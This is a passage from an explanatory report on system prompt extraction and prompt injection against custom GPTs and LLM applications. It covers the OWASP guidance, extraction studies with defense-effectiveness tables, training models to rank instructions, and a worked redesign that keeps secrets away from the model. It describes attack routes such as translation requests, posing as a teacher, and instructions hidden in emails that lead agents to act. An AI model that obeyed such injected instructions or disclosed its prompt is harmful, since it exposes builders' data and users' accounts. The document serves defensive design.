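Zhang and colleagues concluded that easy extraction had led to significant plagiarism. They found similarity, which can have other causes. Two builders may have taken the same prompt from a public collection, or one person may run two accounts. To prove theft by extraction, an investigator would have to show which GPT came first, that its prompt was not already public, and that the second builder had extracted it. OpenAI's chat records might settle the last point, but neither group had access to them.

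## How advice and defences changed, 2024 to December 2026

In 2023, Yu and colleagues advised builders to keep confidential material out of their custom GPTs, because a defensive prompt alone could not protect it. Later security guidance goes further, advising developers to build applications in which the model has no access to secrets.

### Treating the prompt as public

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, gives the plainest version of this advice in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, one of ten entries in its list of security risks for applications built on language models. It tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. A developer treats the prompt as a secret by putting a password in it, and uses it as a security control by stating in it which users may edit records, which leaves the model to check permissions.

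In both cases, OWASP considers the design a more serious problem than the leak. In one of its examples, a bank chatbot's prompt states that customers may transfer up to $5,000 a day and borrow up to $10,000 in total. OWASP warns that an attacker who reads these limits could get around them, but this would work only if the bank relied on the model, rather than its own software, to enforce them.

OWASP also says that attackers can work out many of an application's rules by using it and watching its responses. Wei and colleagues did something similar when they imitated custom GPTs whose instructions they could not get. Attackers could therefore still learn part of a prompt's content even with a perfect defence against extraction.

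Some companies let anyone read their prompts. xAI published the system prompt of its chatbot Grok in 2025 (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, *Just Ask*, 2026). Two coding assistants, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, include their prompts in their open source code. These companies have less to lose than most builders of custom GPTs, because a rival who copies Grok's prompt still doesn't have the model behind it, while a custom GPT may consist only of its prompt.

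### The case for protecting prompts

Many researchers still regard prompts as property worth protecting. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) call them critical intellectual property in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, and warn that someone who steals a prompt can use it to reproduce the service at almost no cost.

A leaked prompt can also help an attacker plan a more serious attack, because it may show which requests the model refuses and what exceptions it makes. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a model that answers more freely in an educational context. An attacker who knows this can pretend to be a teacher.

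Li and colleagues propose measuring this danger by taking the success rate of a later attack that uses the extracted prompt and subtracting the success rate of the same attack without it. On this measure, prompts extracted with their new method scored 6.0% higher on average than prompts extracted with older methods when the target was a chatbot, and 30.5% higher when the targets were agents that operate phones, websites and computers. These figures compare extraction methods with each other, so they don't show how much a leak helps compared with no leak. They suggest that an accurate copy of the prompt is more useful against an agent than against a chatbot.

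Software maintainers still treat prompt leaks as vulnerabilities. OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User* (2026) describes a flaw in Open WebUI, a program organizations can run to give their members a chat interface to language models. The program sent the administrator's system prompts to ordinary users' browsers. The advisory rates the flaw as medium severity (6.5 out of 10) and cites OWASP's entry in support, although OWASP advises against relying on prompts staying secret. The model had no part in this leak, so training it to refuse requests would not have helped.

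Builders have good reason to value their prompts, especially when the whole product is a page of instructions. But Zheng and colleagues themselves conclude that nobody can keep prompts secret with current technology. Builders can still hope to make extraction slower or less accurate.

### Training models to rank instructions

In 2024 OpenAI researchers described a training method called the instruction hierarchy. It teaches a model to put the developer's instructions above the user's when they conflict, and to put both above instructions that arrive through a tool, such as text on a web page. In the earlier recipe assistant example, where the builder asked for confidentiality and the user asked for the exact wording, a model trained this way should refuse the user.

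This works only if the model detects a conflict. If the builder never asked for confidentiality, a request for the instructions doesn't conflict with anything. A request for a translation may not look like a conflict either, and such requests got past the defensive prompts in 2023. OWASP says that training a model not to reveal its prompt can be effective but isn't guaranteed to work.

Results from newer models support this caution. In Wu and colleagues' 2025 test, one basic request still worked on most custom GPTs, though some of those builders may not have asked for secrecy. Zheng and colleagues ran a more controlled test in early 2026. They gave four models a system prompt they had written themselves, so they could check the results against the original, and used an automated agent to try to extract it. They tested the models with no defense, with a plain instruction not to reveal the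 prompt, and with a long defensive prompt that described known attacks and how to respond to them. The table shows how closely the extracted text matched the real prompt in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Model | No defense | Plain instruction | Known attacks described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
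| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain instruction reduced the average score by 6.0%, and the longer defensive prompt reduced it by 18.4%. The smaller effect could easily be chance, because the plain instruction lowered the average by only 0.043, while repeated runs of the same agent against the same model in another of their experiments had standard deviations of up to 0.15. The longer prompt lowered the score on all four models, which is better evidence of a real effect. This result also agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding that custom GPTs with longer and more specific defenses were harder to attack.

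It is unclear how much protection an 18.4% reduction gives a builder. Zheng and colleagues note that every score stayed above 0.5 and take this to mean that attackers could still learn a lot. But two texts on the same subject can have similar meanings even if neither was copied from the other. Interpreting a score of 0.587 would require knowing how well a plausible guess at the prompt would have scored.

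### Did all 41 models have a prompt to steal?

Zheng and colleagues also report extracting the system prompts of 41 commercial models. This result is much weaker than it sounds because they had no original prompts to compare against for most of these models. They instead counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts produced similar text, with a consistency score of at least 0.7.

They reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards developers' requests to many companies' models. Developers who use it normally write the system prompt themselves. Some providers may add hidden instructions, but many of the 41 models may have had none. A model without a system prompt can still answer a question about its instructions by describing how it was trained to behave, and may give much the same description every time.

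The extracted texts look a lot like such descriptions. Zheng and colleagues classify 68% of them as weak, meaning they contained little beyond the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and honest. Only Grok's was close to word for word. Eleven of the models named the wrong company as their developer, an error unlikely to appear in a company's real system prompt. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to training on text written by other companies' models.

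In their defense, Zheng and colleagues report that consistency correlated strongly with accuracy (0.94) in tests where they knew the real prompt. But those tests always had a prompt to find, so the correlation can't show what happens when there isn't one. They also acknowledge that their consistency score measures agreement, not accuracy.

Their tests on finished products are more convincing. The text they extracted from Grok scored 0.89 for similarity with the prompt xAI published. For Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, whose prompts they could check in the source code, the scores were 0.87 and 0.67. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, output nearly 7,000 tokens of instructions after one direct request. So whatever the true number was among the 41, prompt extraction still worked on widely used products in 2026.

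### Longer prompts and hidden output

Most custom GPTs have short prompts and show the user whatever the model writes. Newer applications often have prompts thousands of tokens long, and many show only part of the model's output. Li and colleagues tested an older extraction method under these conditions, using 150 prompts at five levels of complexity, from simple role descriptions of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of 4,000 or more. The extracted text became less accurate as the prompts became more complex.

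The more complex prompts were longer, but they also had more structure, and the fourth level added defenses, so length may not be the main reason they seem harder to extract. Complexity does not seem to prevent extraction, though. Some of the commercial prompts came from public collections of leaked prompts, so someone had already extracted them, and Li and colleagues' method recovered the prompts more accurately than older methods did.

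They also question how earlier studies measured accuracy. In one example, they compared an instruction to summarize a user's calendar with a version telling the model to refuse. The two scored 59 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences, although they mean opposite things. A faithful rewording scored only 2.5. Zhang and Ippolito had set their cutoff for a successful extraction at the equivalent of 60, so their method could nearly count a reversed instruction as a success and would miss a good paraphrase.

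Hiding part of the output also made extraction less accurate. A custom GPT shows the user the model's whole reply, r. In the applications that Li and colleagues describe, the user sees only

g(r)

where g is ordinary code that removes the model's reasoning or turns its reply into an action, such as a click. The less g lets through, the less each reply can disclose. If an application can show only eight different responses, each one carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. An attacker would then need at least 43 responses to learn a random 128-bit access key. That is inconvenient, but a patient attacker could manage it, and a builder would do better to keep the key away from the model altogether.

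### A customer service assistant, redesigned

Suppose a kitchen equipment wholesaler builds a customer service assistant. Its system prompt contains a guide to the company's tone, a rule that loyal customers may get up to 15% off, and an access key for the order system. Its knowledge file lists the prices the company has negotiated with each client. Anyone who extracts all this can imitate the company's style, demand the full discount, perhaps log in to the order system, and find out what competitors pay.

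The tone guide can stay in the prompt because the model needs it, but the company should assume that people will read it. If it leaked, a rival could write emails in the same cheerful tone, a risk the company can probably accept.

The discount limit belongs in ordinary code. When a customer asks for a discount, the model can pass the request to the order system, which checks the customer's account and returns an approved figure. If a customer persuades the model to offer 40%, the order system won't approve it. The model might still write that it has granted 40%, so the checkout price should come from the order system, not the chat. Customers may eventually discover the 15% limit by asking for different amounts, but they can't exceed it.

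The access key should stay on the company's server. When the model requests information about an order, the server's code adds the key and sends the request, so the key never enters the model's input. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* similarly advises developers to keep access keys out of chats and source code. If the key has already been in a prompt, the company should cancel it and issue a new one, because it can't know who has copied the old one.

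The price list needs the biggest change. The company should replace the file with a lookup that returns one client's price for one product. The server must identify the client from the login. If the model supplied the client's name instead, a user could prompt it to request another client's prices, and the lookup would return them. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a suitable arrangement, in which the builder runs a server that authenticates users and gives the model a limited set of tools.

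After these changes, a successful prompt injection would disclose the tone guide and perhaps the user's own prices. An output filter could still help, for instance by blocking a reply that mentions another client. OWASP prefers an independent check like this to an instruction in the prompt. But a filter can miss disguised text, as Zhang and Ippolito found, and one that checks only the model's replies can't stop a leak like Open WebUI's. Turning off unneeded tools removes some routes for a leak, such as file downloads, but the model can still write out anything it has been given.

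### Applications that can act

Indirect injection becomes the larger danger once an application can send emails, change records or spend money for its user. The attacker doesn't need to be a customer or know the system prompt, because an instruction hidden in an incoming email may be enough. The assistant then acts with its user's permissions, so the harm can go beyond disclosing the prompt to sending an invoice to a stranger or canceling an order. Training a model to give such instructions low priority should make this less likely, but OWASP warns that models may not always follow trained behavior. It therefore recommends running permission checks outside the model and using separate agents, each with the least access its task requires. OpenAI likewise limits plugins to the permissions of the accounts they connect to. Permission limits can't stop a harmful action that the user is allowed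 to take, so an application should ask the user to approve important actions.

### From custom GPTs to plugins

OpenAI is replacing custom GPTs with plugins, which combine instructions, reference files and connections to other services. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Discontinuing Custom GPTs and Moving to Plugin Architecture* (2026) reported in October that the new system covers ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, people with personal accounts can no longer create custom GPTs, and affected Enterprise customers lost that ability on October 26.

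The standard retirement date is December 11, 2026. A later date applies to workspaces in FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services, and to Enterprise workspaces with an approved extension. In the autumn, OpenAI gave this later date as February 11, 2027, but when Januschewsky (2026), in *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet*, checked OpenAI's migration guide on December 7, it listed February 28. February 28 is probably current, but OpenAI tells customers to follow the notice for their own workspace.

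A builder's instructions become a "skill" in the new plugin, and the knowledge files become its reference files. Custom actions do not transfer, according to Januschewsky. More careful builders, who used actions to keep data on an outside service and release it one record at a time, have to set up that connection again, while a builder who uploaded a whole price list can move it with little effort.

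New plugins start out private. In a company workspace, the owner can share one with invited people, with anyone in the workspace who has the link, or through the workspace's directory. OpenAI says access doesn't include permission to edit the plugin, and users can review its skills before installing it. It doesn't say who can read the full instructions or reference files. Custom GPTs in managed workspaces had clearer settings, because OpenAI distinguished between those who could chat with a GPT, those who could view its configuration and those who could edit it.

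Users can read the instructions in plugins that developers and teams distribute through their own catalogs. OpenAI's *Package your plugin* explains that ChatGPT installs these plugins in a folder on the user's computer. The instructions are in a text file in that folder, so a user can open them without asking the model. Until OpenAI says otherwise about other plugins, a builder should assume that anyone who can install one can also read its contents, and should check old knowledge files for confidential material before sharing the replacement.
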